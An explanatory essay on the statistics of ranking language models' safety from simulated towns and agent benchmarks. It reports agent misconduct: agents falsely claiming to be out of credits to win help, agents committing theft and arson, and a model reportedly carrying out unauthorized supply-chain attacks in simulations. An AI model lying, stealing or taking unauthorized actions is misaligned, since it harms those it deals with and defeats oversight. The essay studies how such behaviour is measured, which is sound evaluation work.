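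*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, can predict worse results than anyone has observed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful response. They then used the way the largest of these probabilities rose with the number of queries to forecast risks for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Angell and colleagues estimated risks for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and used those estimates to predict the worst risk among the rest. Both methods start from many separate queries, and ten runs of a simulated town don't provide a comparable sample.

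### Finding rare harms with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues also used *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. They altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000.

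The estimated risks depended heavily on how requests were worded. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's risk rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but can hardly explain such a large gap.

Importance sampling would be difficult to apply to a whole town. It requires access to the model's weights, which rules out the Claude, Gemini and GPT models in Emergence World. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations that multiplies the importance weights of all the replies, but they tested only single replies. Across 18,000 actions, independent importance weights that each vary by about 10% would typically change the product by a factor of more than half a million, so a few runs would determine the estimate.

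*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the tested model's weights. It searches in stages for prompts that cause increasingly severe behavior, while tracking how probable those prompts are. The tracking is essential because finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, use extreme amounts of computing resources. These probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, so they are useful for comparing models but don't predict what ordinary users will see.

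If researchers can save and restart a simulated town, they might be able to estimate the chance of a rare collapse in stages. If 10% of runs reach a first arson, and 10% of those go on to collapse, then 1% of all runs collapse this way. Researchers could estimate each 10% with far fewer runs than they would need to observe several collapses directly. They would need to restart from many different saved towns, because copies of one town share everything that happened before the arson.

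### What earlier evidence can add

The bounds so far don't account for anything known about a model before the first run. A Bayesian analysis includes that knowledge as a prior. A convenient prior for the chance of an incident is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. It is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* runs with an incident and *b* clean ones. After *n* new clean runs, *b* becomes *b* + *n*. When *a* is 1, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*b* + *n*)).

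| Prior worth | Bound before any runs | After 5 clean runs | After 59 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident in 2 runs | 95% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1 incident in 20 runs | 14.6% | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 incident in 100 runs | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

The first prior is *uniform*, so it treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. An analyst with the third prior can report a bound of 2.8% after five clean runs, but the bound was already 3.0% before the first one. The low bound comes almost entirely from the prior, which is a good reason for suspicion if the model's developer chose that prior.

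No prior is neutral when a run has no incidents. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) showed that priors meant to express ignorance can give very different answers in this case. After ten trials without an event, the upper bound on the event rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior.

They prefer a prior based on real evidence. In one of their examples, 167 patients received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and it would be surprising if the new one were many times worse. With a prior based on that experience, the bound falls to 0.11%.

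Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious bound can be misleading in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the posterior mean gave 5.3%. The rule of three gave a lower chance because it overstated the false-positive rate, which made her positive result seem like weaker evidence of the disorder.

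For a simulated town, the best prior evidence would be earlier runs of the same model in similar towns. Results from ordinary chat tests are less relevant, and even a change of neighbors can matter, as Kade's violations in the mixed town suggest. Analysts can account for these differences by giving earlier runs less weight, for example by counting ten old runs as two new ones. The discount depends on judgment, so they should publish the bound with and without the prior and list the runs used to form the prior.

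## Would the order survive a different prompt, measure, world or set of companions?

Extra runs of a simulation give a more precise average for each model in that simulation. They can't show whether the models would keep the same order if the researchers laid out the instructions differently, counted lies as well as crimes, built another town or gave the models other neighbors.

### One persona in three layouts

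In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much small prompt changes alter the outcome of a game. Two agents running on the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 point each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned nothing. The prompt described each agent as strategic and eager to maximize its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as prose, as a bullet list and as a table, aiming to keep the meaning the same, and ran each version 30 times with different seeds.

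Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with prose. Chance can't explain this gap. Cooperation rates lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation across runs can't be much more than 50 points. With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of the gap is therefore at most about 13 points, and the observed gap is almost six times that.

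The effect of the layout depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Gap in cooperation between layouts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | About 1 |

When layout affects models this unevenly, it can reverse their ranking. GPT-5.2's two cooperation rates are 76 points apart, so the lower one is at most 24% and the higher one at least 76%. DeepSeek's rate hardly changes. If it lies anywhere between about 25% and 75%, DeepSeek is the more cooperative model with one layout and the less cooperative one with the other. If DeepSeek almost always cooperates or almost always defects, the order may stay the same, but the gap between the two models still changes by about 75 points. Running more games with only the prose layout would not reveal this effect.

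Other changes had smaller effects, and it would have been hard to predict which ones. Describing the same choices in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, made GPT-5.2 more cooperative. Showing the game's history as a table instead of a narrative, or adding summary statistics, usually changed its cooperation rate by less than 10 points.

Ju, Williams and colleagues at Meta (2024) had already found a similar problem in simulated debates. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, they compared language-model agents with a mathematical model in which people move towards the average opinion of like-minded neighbors. Minor rewording of the prompt, or even extra blank space, changed how closely the agents followed the mathematical model.

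A model's sensitivity to prompts when tested as a single agent may not match its sensitivity in a group, though single-agent tests would take less compute. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* reports that interaction between agents amplified the effects of some prompt changes and dampened those of others, depending on the model.

### Changing the simulated world

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents discussed the regulation of advanced AI. Each agent had a fixed opinion and saw only its direct neighbors' posts. Over 15 rounds, agents could post, repost, reply or do nothing. The researchers measured what share of interactions were between agents on the same side and counted a share clearly above 50% as an echo chamber. They again ran each condition 30 times, mainly with GPT-5.2.

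Whether an echo chamber formed depended on who was connected to whom at the start. The share of interactions between agents on the same side was 46% in the network where neighbors were least likely to agree and 54% in a network with slightly more like-minded neighbors. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised that share to 57%. Changing how often agents were active or how far back they remembered had no significant effect.

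The researchers then changed which agents had the most connections. They built four networks with the same number of connections per agent as before and about the same agreement between neighbors as in the network that produced 54%. Yet the share of same-side interactions in these four networks ranged from 69% to 76%, a jump that Ye and colleagues don't discuss. It may have occurred because they seem to have used a single network for each condition, so all 30 runs shared its peculiarities. If so, the narrow confidence intervals around these shares apply only to those particular networks, and another network built to the same specification could give a result well outside them.

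### Why more setups help when more runs don't

The equation used earlier for a model's score needs two more terms if researchers want to generalize beyond one setup:

score = overall mean + model effect + setup effect + model-by-setup effect + run effect

The *setup effect* raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order. For example, a town with more opportunities for theft may have more crime whichever model runs it. The *model-by-setup effect* is the extra advantage or disadvantage that a setup gives a particular model, such as the bullet list's large effect on GPT-5.2 and tiny effect on DeepSeek.

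As before, B is the between-model variance and W the run-to-run variance. Let V be the variance of the model-by-setup effects. If researchers run each model k times in each of s setups, the error variance of its average, leaving out the setup effects that all models share, is

V/s + W/(sk)

With one setup, this is V + W/k. More runs increase k, which shrinks only the second term, so the error variance can never fall below V. More setups increase s, which shrinks both terms. The reliability of a ranking that is meant to apply across setups is therefore

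B / (B + V/s + W/(sk))

A study with one setup can't separate B from V, because a model that is good in general and one that happens to suit the setup produce the same scores. Pan and colleagues used one market for every run of Business Arena, a limit they acknowledge, so the between-model variance of 2.53 billion is an estimate of B + V.

The table shows how reliable the ranking would be for markets in general if a third of that variance came from how well each model suits this particular market.

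| Markets | Runs per model in each | Total runs per model | Reliability across markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.88 |

Ten times as many runs in the same market barely raise the reliability, while spreading the original ten runs over ten markets raises it from 0.63 to 0.88. The one-third share is an assumption and could be much smaller or larger. Estimating it would take at least two markets, with repeated runs in at least some of them.

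When researchers compare two models across setups, the setup is the unit of analysis. Suppose GPT-5.2 cooperates 90% of the time with prose and 14% with bullet points, while DeepSeek cooperates 50% and 51% of the time. These levels are invented, but the gaps between layouts match the reported ones. GPT-5.2 leads by 40 points with prose and trails by 37 with bullet points, so its average lead is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 38.5 points calculated from the two differences. Even with 30 runs for each model and layout, two layouts provide almost no evidence about which model is more cooperative in general. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take about 30 layouts.

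This calculation treats the layouts as a random sample from all the layouts people might use. If only three are in use, testing all three removes this source of error, and a developer who has already settled on a prompt needs to test only that one. Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a persona, from changes to the social situation, such as who is connected to whom. Averaging makes more sense for the first kind. For the second, separate results are more useful, because an average would hide that a model behaves well in a rich town and badly in a poor one.

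### Crimes, lies and time at risk

Measuring something else in the same runs can also change the order. The Claude agents in Emergence World committed no crimes, but their town had more confirmed lies than any other. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag every logged action that looked deceptive, then checked the flags against the town's records of credits, votes and actions. Typically, an agent told its neighbors that it had run out of credits and would shut down without help, while the records showed that it still had some.

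| World | Recorded crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok | 183 | 4 |
| Mixed | 237 or 352 | 12 |
| Gemini | 683 | 5 |

Claude's count leaves out 11 more flags, which came from agents spreading false claims as part of declared experiments on their neighbors.

A single safety score would have to weigh lies against crimes. Claude ranks above Gemini unless one lie counts for more than about 53 crimes, so almost any reader would put Claude ahead. But GPT-5-mini overtakes Claude once a lie counts for more than a ninth of a crime, so the order of those two depends on a value judgment that more runs can't settle.

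The figure of 18 also exaggerates how often Claude's agents lied, because a false claim told to five neighbors counts five times. Akkil and colleagues trace all 29 of Claude's flags to about six episodes. Claude's agents also had more time to lie. They told 1.2 confirmed lies a day over 15 days, compared with about one a day in the Grok town. Grok's 183 crimes made up 4.6% of its agents' actions, which implies about 4,000 actions and one confirmed lie per thousand. The earlier estimate of roughly 18,000 actions in the Claude town gives the same rate. The total logged across all five towns suggests that Claude's agents may have taken up to twice as many actions, which would lower their rate by as much as half.

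Unequal time also distorts the crime totals, as Gizmodo noted. The table compares the two worlds in several ways.

| Measure | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Total crimes | 183 | 683 |
| Crimes per day | 46 | 46 |
| Crimes per 100 actions | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Crimes per living agent per day | 4.6 to about 9 | 4.6 |
| Actions flagged as violations on the first four dates | 315 | 131 |

Gemini looks far worse than Grok by total crimes, slightly worse per action and no worse per day. Grok has no crime rate per survivor, because none of its agents survived, but its crimes can be divided by the total number of days its agents were alive. That rate would match Gemini's if all ten agents had lived until the end of the fourth day, and would be about twice as high if they died at an even pace.

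The last row is the fairest comparison of early behavior because it covers the same dates in both towns. It suggests that Grok's agents were more than twice as lawless as Gemini's while both populations were active. These figures count everything the language model flagged, which includes more than completed crimes, so counting only completed crimes over the same days would be more accurate. None of these rates includes the deaths of all ten Grok agents, which many readers would consider the study's worst outcome.

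The ranking in Business Arena also depends on the measure. Opus 4.8 finished seventh by net worth but converted 84% of the customer inquiries it answered into sales, the best rate of all 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most profitable model, came second to last with 57%. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.25, so the profit ranking wouldn't help a company choose a model for customer service.

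### Different companions

In a multi-agent simulation, the other agents are part of a model's setup, and they can determine the ranking even when nothing is left to chance. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, one fixed strategy always defects, while another, *tit for tat*, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. Tit for tat averages 3 points per round against both unconditional cooperators and other tit-for-tat players. The defector averages 5 against the cooperators but only 1.4 against tit for tat. If the opponents are a mix of these two types, the defector ranks first when more than about 44% always cooperate, and tit for tat ranks first when fewer do.

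Emergence World's mixed town shows how a model's behavior can change among other models. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of actions that were crimes in the mixed town with the share in each model's own town.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

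Grok's rate was about as high as Gemini's in single-model towns, but only a tenth of Gemini's in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the mostly law-abiding agents around Grok. They see the opposite influence on Claude, whose agent Kade retaliated after repeated arson. Claude's offenses in the mixed town were two thefts and a threat, though IFLScience described them as "a few violent crimes".

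Social influence is a plausible explanation, but Grok also played fewer roles in the mixed town. It played all ten characters in its own town but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed one. Gemini played the mixed town's conflict mediator and resource strategist, two roles that had both taken part in the first day's violence in the Grok town. If those two roles caused much of the Grok town's crime, Grok's rate would have fallen in the mixed town even without any influence from its neighbors.

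Akkil and colleagues argue that crime rates depend on an agent's model, not its role. They cite Kade, the risk researcher, who committed crimes in 0.07% of actions when running on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when running on Grok in the Grok town. But Kade's companions also differed between those towns. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had crime rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so the model can't be the whole explanation.

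Chance is also hard to rule out. Gemini ran the two agents who committed 91% of the mixed town's crimes. If the model made no difference and the researchers had assigned models to characters at random, the two worst offenders would have shared a model about 18% of the time, and both would have run on Gemini about 7% of the time. Gemini's record in its own town makes a real effect likely, but the mixed town adds little evidence for it.

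Claude's record on honesty also changed with its companions. The all-Claude town had the most confirmed lies of any single-model town, but none of the 12 in the mixed town came from the two Claude agents there. A ranking by honesty would therefore put Claude last among the single-model towns but, at least by count, first or tied for first in the mixed one. Claude's flags come from only about six episodes, so this difference could easily be luck.

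Researchers could separate the effects of role and model by rotating the models. If each group of characters sharing a model switched to the next model after each run, every model would play every character once in four runs. Repeating the rotation with different groups would show how much the results depend on chance and on which characters share a model.

Another option is to keep the companions fixed and replace only the agents under test. Melting Pot, a set of tests that Leibo and colleagues published in 2021, places trained agents among background agents they have not met. Giving every model the same companions makes the comparison fairer, but the resulting order still applies only to those companions. A town of ten agents drawn from four models can have 286 mixtures, before considering who plays which role, so testing them all is impractical.

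### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Many leaderboards reduce head-to-head results to one number per player. The best-known method is *Elo*, which began in chess. It predicts the probability that A beats B from the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Elo ratings work if strength is roughly one-dimensional. Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, as in a noisy game of rock, paper, scissors. If each pair plays equally often, all three win half their games and get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

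No other ratings can solve this. Under the formula, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must multiply to 1, because the rating differences around the loop cancel out. Here each pair has odds of 7 to 3, so the product is about 12.7, and more games would not remove the mismatch.

In a cycle, the winner also depends on who enters. If a developer enters a second copy of B, A has two opponents it usually beats, and its average win rate rises to 57%. B's stays at 50%, and C's falls to 43%. Adding a copy of C instead would put B first. This matters for AI leaderboards, where one company may enter several similar versions of its model.

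In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first splits the results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part, and gives each player extra numbers to describe the cycles. This improves predictions but no longer produces a simple list. The second, *Nash averaging*, is based on a game in which two people each secretly choose a player from the table, and the person whose player beats the other's wins. In equilibrium, both people choose each of A, B and C a third of the time. The method scores every player against that mixture, so A, B and C tie. Adding copies of B doesn't change the scores, because the copies share B's third.

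Nash averaging is less suitable for a safety ranking. Players that lose to everyone get no weight in the equilibrium, so a model's conduct towards them doesn't affect its score. But a regulator may want to know how a model treats weak or gullible neighbors in a simulated town.

In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) studied how luck in game results affects rankings from α-Rank. This method models a population that repeatedly switches to strategies that do better against its current one, and ranks each strategy by how much time the population spends on it. A small error in one estimated result can reverse a switch and rearrange the ranking. The researchers calculated how many games are enough to get the ranking right with a chosen probability. They also designed a procedure for running more games between pairs whose winner is still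 unclear, and showed how to calculate the ranking's uncertainty from uncertainty about the results.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) later showed in *On the Limitations of the Elo* that Elo can misjudge players even when there are no cycles and the players have a clear order of strength. They suggested giving each player one score for skill and another for consistency. Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents and combine the votes with established election rules.

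The voting approach can also combine measures that disagree. If crimes, confirmed deceptions and survival each get one vote on the single-model towns in Emergence World, Claude beats GPT-5-mini and Grok by two votes to one and ties with Gemini. Each of the other three models loses to at least one rival. This result doesn't require deciding how many lies are as bad as one crime, but it does depend on which measures get a vote, and it ignores how large the differences are.

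Emergence World has no head-to-head results that could reveal a cycle. Until someone tests enough mixtures of models to look for one, a table of each model's results with each set of companions would be more informative than a single rating.

### Do agent rankings carry over to new tests?

If a ranking reflects lasting differences between agents, it should predict their order on tests that weren't used to create it. A 2025 competition with 149 teams, described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), provides some direct evidence. Teams submitted multi-agent systems for industrial tasks that ran from reading sensors to taking action. They had a public leaderboard, but the organizers also scored the systems on hidden scenarios.

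*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between the public and hidden rankings for the 20 teams compared on planning, so the public order was a useful but imperfect guide to the hidden one. For the 13 teams compared on carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Thirteen teams are too few to tell whether the public leaderboard was worthless or moderately informative for that track.

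A low correlation doesn't prove that the order changes on new tests, because luck in either ranking also lowers it. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation between two sets of scores is

true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If both planning rankings had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.69 would imply a true correlation of about 0.86. Patel and colleagues propose treating a rank correlation of 0.85 or more as a sign that rankings carry over well, so this correction alone could change the conclusion about whether these rankings do. The planning rankings' reliability may well have been limited, since the 20 teams had only eight different public scores. Researchers testing whether a ranking carries over should therefore repeat both tests and estimate how consistent each test's rankings are across repeats.

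Other results in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* point to limited transfer. Among six varied agent benchmarks, the rank correlation between any two ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. In a study of industrial maintenance, the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer language of real operators. These drops show that a score from one test can greatly overstate performance on another, but the order of the models could still hold if they all lost about the same amount.

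Patel and colleagues suggest ranking agents by their average results, minus penalties for unstable ranks on new tests and uneven results across scenarios. They have not yet chosen the weights or tested whether this score predicts future results better than a plain average. Most of their evidence comes from extensions of one industrial benchmark, so it may not apply to simulated societies.

For simulated towns, the closest evidence comes from the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt. The three runs mentioned earlier had at most 33 crimes each, compared with 183 in the original Grok town. The later Grok model, the new code and chance could all have contributed to the difference. The rebuilt town was run only with Grok, so the result can't show whether the order of the models would stay the same.

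A fair test would be to run the same models in a second, independently designed town. Four models can finish in 24 different orders, so the second town would reproduce the first town's order by luck about 4% of the time. Exact agreement would therefore be fairly good evidence that the order carries over. A partial match would be much harder to interpret. A study with 15 models, like Business Arena, would be a far better test.

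## When is a public claim that one model is safer justified?

A public claim about a model's safety needs more evidence the further it generalizes beyond the simulation runs it is based on. The table lists four claims, from narrowest to broadest, with the minimum evidence that could support each.

| Claim | Runs | Setups | Measures | Uncertainty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This happened once" | One | One | A clear definition of the event | None, but others must be able to check the logs |
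| "This model did worse on average in this simulation" | Four or five per model, often far more | One | One, chosen before the runs | An interval for the gap that excludes zero |
| "It does worse across simulations of this kind" | One per model in each setup | About six | The same one in every setup | An interval based on how the gap varies between setups |
| "It is less safe" | Enough to limit the risk of rare, severe harm | Several kinds of simulation, plus records of real use | Every harm that matters to users | An interval for each harm, and any weights used to combine them |

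Four or five runs are enough for a claim about averages only if the two models' results don't overlap. To be called the safest of a group, a model must also beat every other model in it, so its simultaneous rank interval should contain only first place.

The figure of six setups comes from the chance that the same model would do worse in every setup if the two were equally good. That chance is about 6% with five setups and 3% with six. Testing every pair among four models would take eight setups. Fewer are enough if the gap is similar everywhere. For example, if the gaps in three towns are 500, 600 and 700 crimes, the 95% interval for the average gap is about 350 to 850, provided that the gaps across towns follow a bell curve. But the towns have to be designed independently, and six towns whose prompts all offer punching as a route to influence would not be independent in that respect.

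The US standards agency NIST makes a similar distinction for question-based tests. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider intervals because the questions are only a sample. Among the 22 models NIST analyzed, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. One simulated town is like a test with one question, so it provides no estimate of how much results vary between towns.

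The claim that one model is safer overall is easiest to defend when that model does at least as well as the other on every harm. Claude doesn't meet that condition against Gemini in Emergence World, because its agents committed fewer crimes but told more confirmed lies. The narrower claim that Claude's agents were less violent doesn't require weighing crimes against lies.

### Where the headlines stand

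Fortune's statement that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days describes one run, and the logs support it. Claims about a single run can still be wrong. Angelo also wrote that Claude's town had the highest civic participation, but Akkil and colleagues report that participation was highest in the mixed town.

The claim that "Claude was the safest" needs at least a comparison of averages, which the published evidence only partly supports. The paper remarks that each world kept its character, which makes it plausible that Claude is safer than Gemini on crime. Claude and GPT-5-mini differ by only two crimes, but all of GPT-5-mini's agents died, and many readers would count that against it. If safety means few crimes and few deaths, five published runs of each model, all similar to the ones Emergence AI chose to show, would make the claim defensible for this town.

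IBTimes UK wrote that Grok "caused" the collapse of its society. Three of the five towns lost more than half their agents, so survival in this town may be difficult for many models. To blame Grok, researchers would have to show that its towns collapse more often than other models' towns. Live Science's phrase "inclined to commit crimes" would require evidence from several towns.

The evidence would support the headline "In one simulated town, Claude's agents committed no crimes and Grok's died out in four days."

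### Should claims be no stronger than the checks behind them?

Ye and colleagues showed that the layout of a persona can greatly change a game's outcome. They propose that claims from social simulations should be no stronger than the robustness checks that support them, and they distinguish three types of claim.

- *Exploratory* claims suggest a pattern worth studying. They need modest checks, enough to show that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model.
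- *Mechanism* claims explain why an outcome occurs. They need checks on the agents' descriptions and memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the measures.
- *Policy* claims recommend an action, and need the strongest checks.

The requirements also rise with the stakes and with how open-ended the simulation is. Researchers would first state their claim and decide which changes to the setup are relevant to it. They would then register the changes they plan to make and the criteria for deciding whether the claim still holds, and report the results. The verdict would be robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

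Based on the researchers' own experiments, a claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate would be implementation-sensitive, because the result depends on how the persona is laid out. The echo chamber formed in only some networks, which supports a scope-limited claim about those networks.

Emergence World is a harder test of the proposal because its paper makes all three types of claim. Akkil and colleagues make an exploratory claim by presenting the study as an illustration, a mechanism claim by arguing that surrounding agents' norms change a model's behavior, and a policy claim by recommending that safety certification test models in representative mixtures. The proposed rule correctly flags the mechanism claim as too strong, because the study used one cast of characters and one set of prompts. The drop in Grok's crime rate in the mixed town could have come from its roles or from luck.

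The rule works less well for the policy claim. The reason to test mixtures is that a model with a clean record in one setting might break the rules in another. A single run can show that this is possible, as the thefts by Kade, a Claude agent, did. Some sensible recommendations assume very little, so they need less evidence.

Ye and colleagues also designed the rule for simulations of human society, where the language model is one of the design choices to vary. A ranking compares the models themselves, so researchers should make the same changes to the other design choices for every model and check whether the gap between models remains.

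A verdict of "robust" can also rest on very few checks. Suppose researchers pick three layouts at random and two models rank in the same order in all three. As many as 63% of possible layouts could still reverse that order, by the calculation used earlier for clean runs. Ye and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable alternatives instead of two, but don't set a number. Researchers who use the rule should publish the number of alternatives they tried along with the verdict.

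### The case for publishing a single run

A single run can refute a claim that a model never does something. If a developer says its agents don't steal, one logged theft disproves the claim, provided the log is accurate and a software fault didn't cause the theft. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was similarly justified in publishing a report on a single incident, in which an agent took unauthorized actions during a routine cybersecurity test.

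Proof that a behavior is possible can't rank models, because most behaviors are possible for most models. Akkil and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that a suitable prompt can draw out any behavior the underlying model has some probability of producing, however small. Counts of known incidents can't rank models reliably either, because popular models get more testing. If two models each have a 5% chance of an incident per run, one tested 100 times will almost certainly have an incident on record, while one tested five times has a 23% chance of having one. A report of an incident should therefore include the number of runs without one.

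A large difference between models can be detected in few runs, which is a good reason to start with a small study of four or five runs of each model, but not to stop at one run.

Cost is a more serious problem. Luettgau and colleagues note that solving a single task in a complex agent test often costs hundreds of dollars. Researchers have found large savings in other kinds of tests. In a test with 200 items and ten repeats, the stopping method in *Knowing When to Stop* cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HELM, a broad benchmark, kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing.

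Those tests had many separate items to drop, while a simulated town may have only five runs in total. Shortening the runs is also risky, since UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what the newest agents can do. A tight budget is therefore a good reason to publish a small study with a narrow claim. Ye and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that their checks cost too much. They say that weaker claims need fewer checks, and that researchers can say which ones they skipped.

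The strongest argument against high standards of evidence is that people can be hurt while a team stays silent to meet them. Suppose a team sees a model drain other agents' accounts and decides to complete 30 runs of 15 days each before telling anyone. Users face the risk for two more weeks if all the runs happen at the same time, and for more than a year if they happen one after another. The team can warn users immediately without calling the model the least safe. It can publish what it saw, say that it happened in one run, and add the comparison later.

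UK AISI worded its finding on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carefully. In September 2026, it reported that "in simulations" the model carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. The finding is alarming, but it specifies the model, behavior, setting and comparison models, so no one could reasonably read it as a ranking of OpenAI against its competitors.

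### The costs of wrong praise and wrong blame

Falsely claiming that model A is safer than model B may lead a hospital or bank to give model A too much freedom when it is dangerous. It also hurts model B's developer and can push users towards something worse.

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G the benefit of publishing it if it is true, and L the loss from publishing it if it is false. Publishing does more good than harm on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that

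p > L / (L + G)

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, making the claim is justified when it is more than 50% likely to be true. If a false claim does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and at 19 times it is 95%. In Business Arena, there was a 78% probability that Gemini 3.1 Pro's true average was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Announcing that Gemini is better would make sense only if a false announcement did less than about 3.5 times as much harm as a true one did good.

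Calculating p, the probability that the claim is true, requires a prior as well as the data, so a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that p is 95%. Readers may disagree about the prior. They may also disagree about L and G, and publishing p lets them apply their own thresholds.

A warning can often be justified on weaker evidence than a claim that a model is safer, because missing a dangerous model is often worse than raising a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, a warning is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In the earlier example of a regulator with a limit of 500 crimes, the regulator would warn about the model with a 16% chance of exceeding the limit, but not about the one with a 2% chance. The warning should say only that the model may exceed the limit, since it probably doesn't. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because people stop paying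 attention to warnings.

Researchers can choose a study's error rates before it starts, based on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose they want to test whether a new model is worse than an old one. They could use a test that wrongly flags 5% of equally good models and misses 20% of those that are worse by the amount the study is designed to detect. With the same number of runs, they could instead wrongly flag 20% and miss 5%. The first option is better for a newspaper ranking, and the second is better for deciding which models to examine further.

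A developer that advertises its model as the safest gains customers if people believe the claim, but users suffer most of the harm if it is wrong. The developer is therefore likely to publish the claim with too little evidence, so buyers should ask for more evidence from a developer than from an independent laboratory.

### Official guidance and advertising law

Government guidance covers much of the statistics but little that is specific to ranking models in simulated societies. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, for technical staff who test language models and agents. Its practices are voluntary and, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), include quantifying uncertainty, sharing test details and qualifying the claims drawn from a test. The draft also warns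 that prompt format and other conditions can change results in ways the statistical analysis doesn't capture.

The Princeton researchers wanted the guidance to go further. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably. They asked NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to warn against taking a single run as proof of reliability. They also wanted reports to include the worst outcomes along with the average.

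*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining precisely what a test measures, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. The network is made up of government bodies from ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. The document does not cover tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results, all of which are involved in a safety ranking from a simulated town. A newer draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, but it concerns how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

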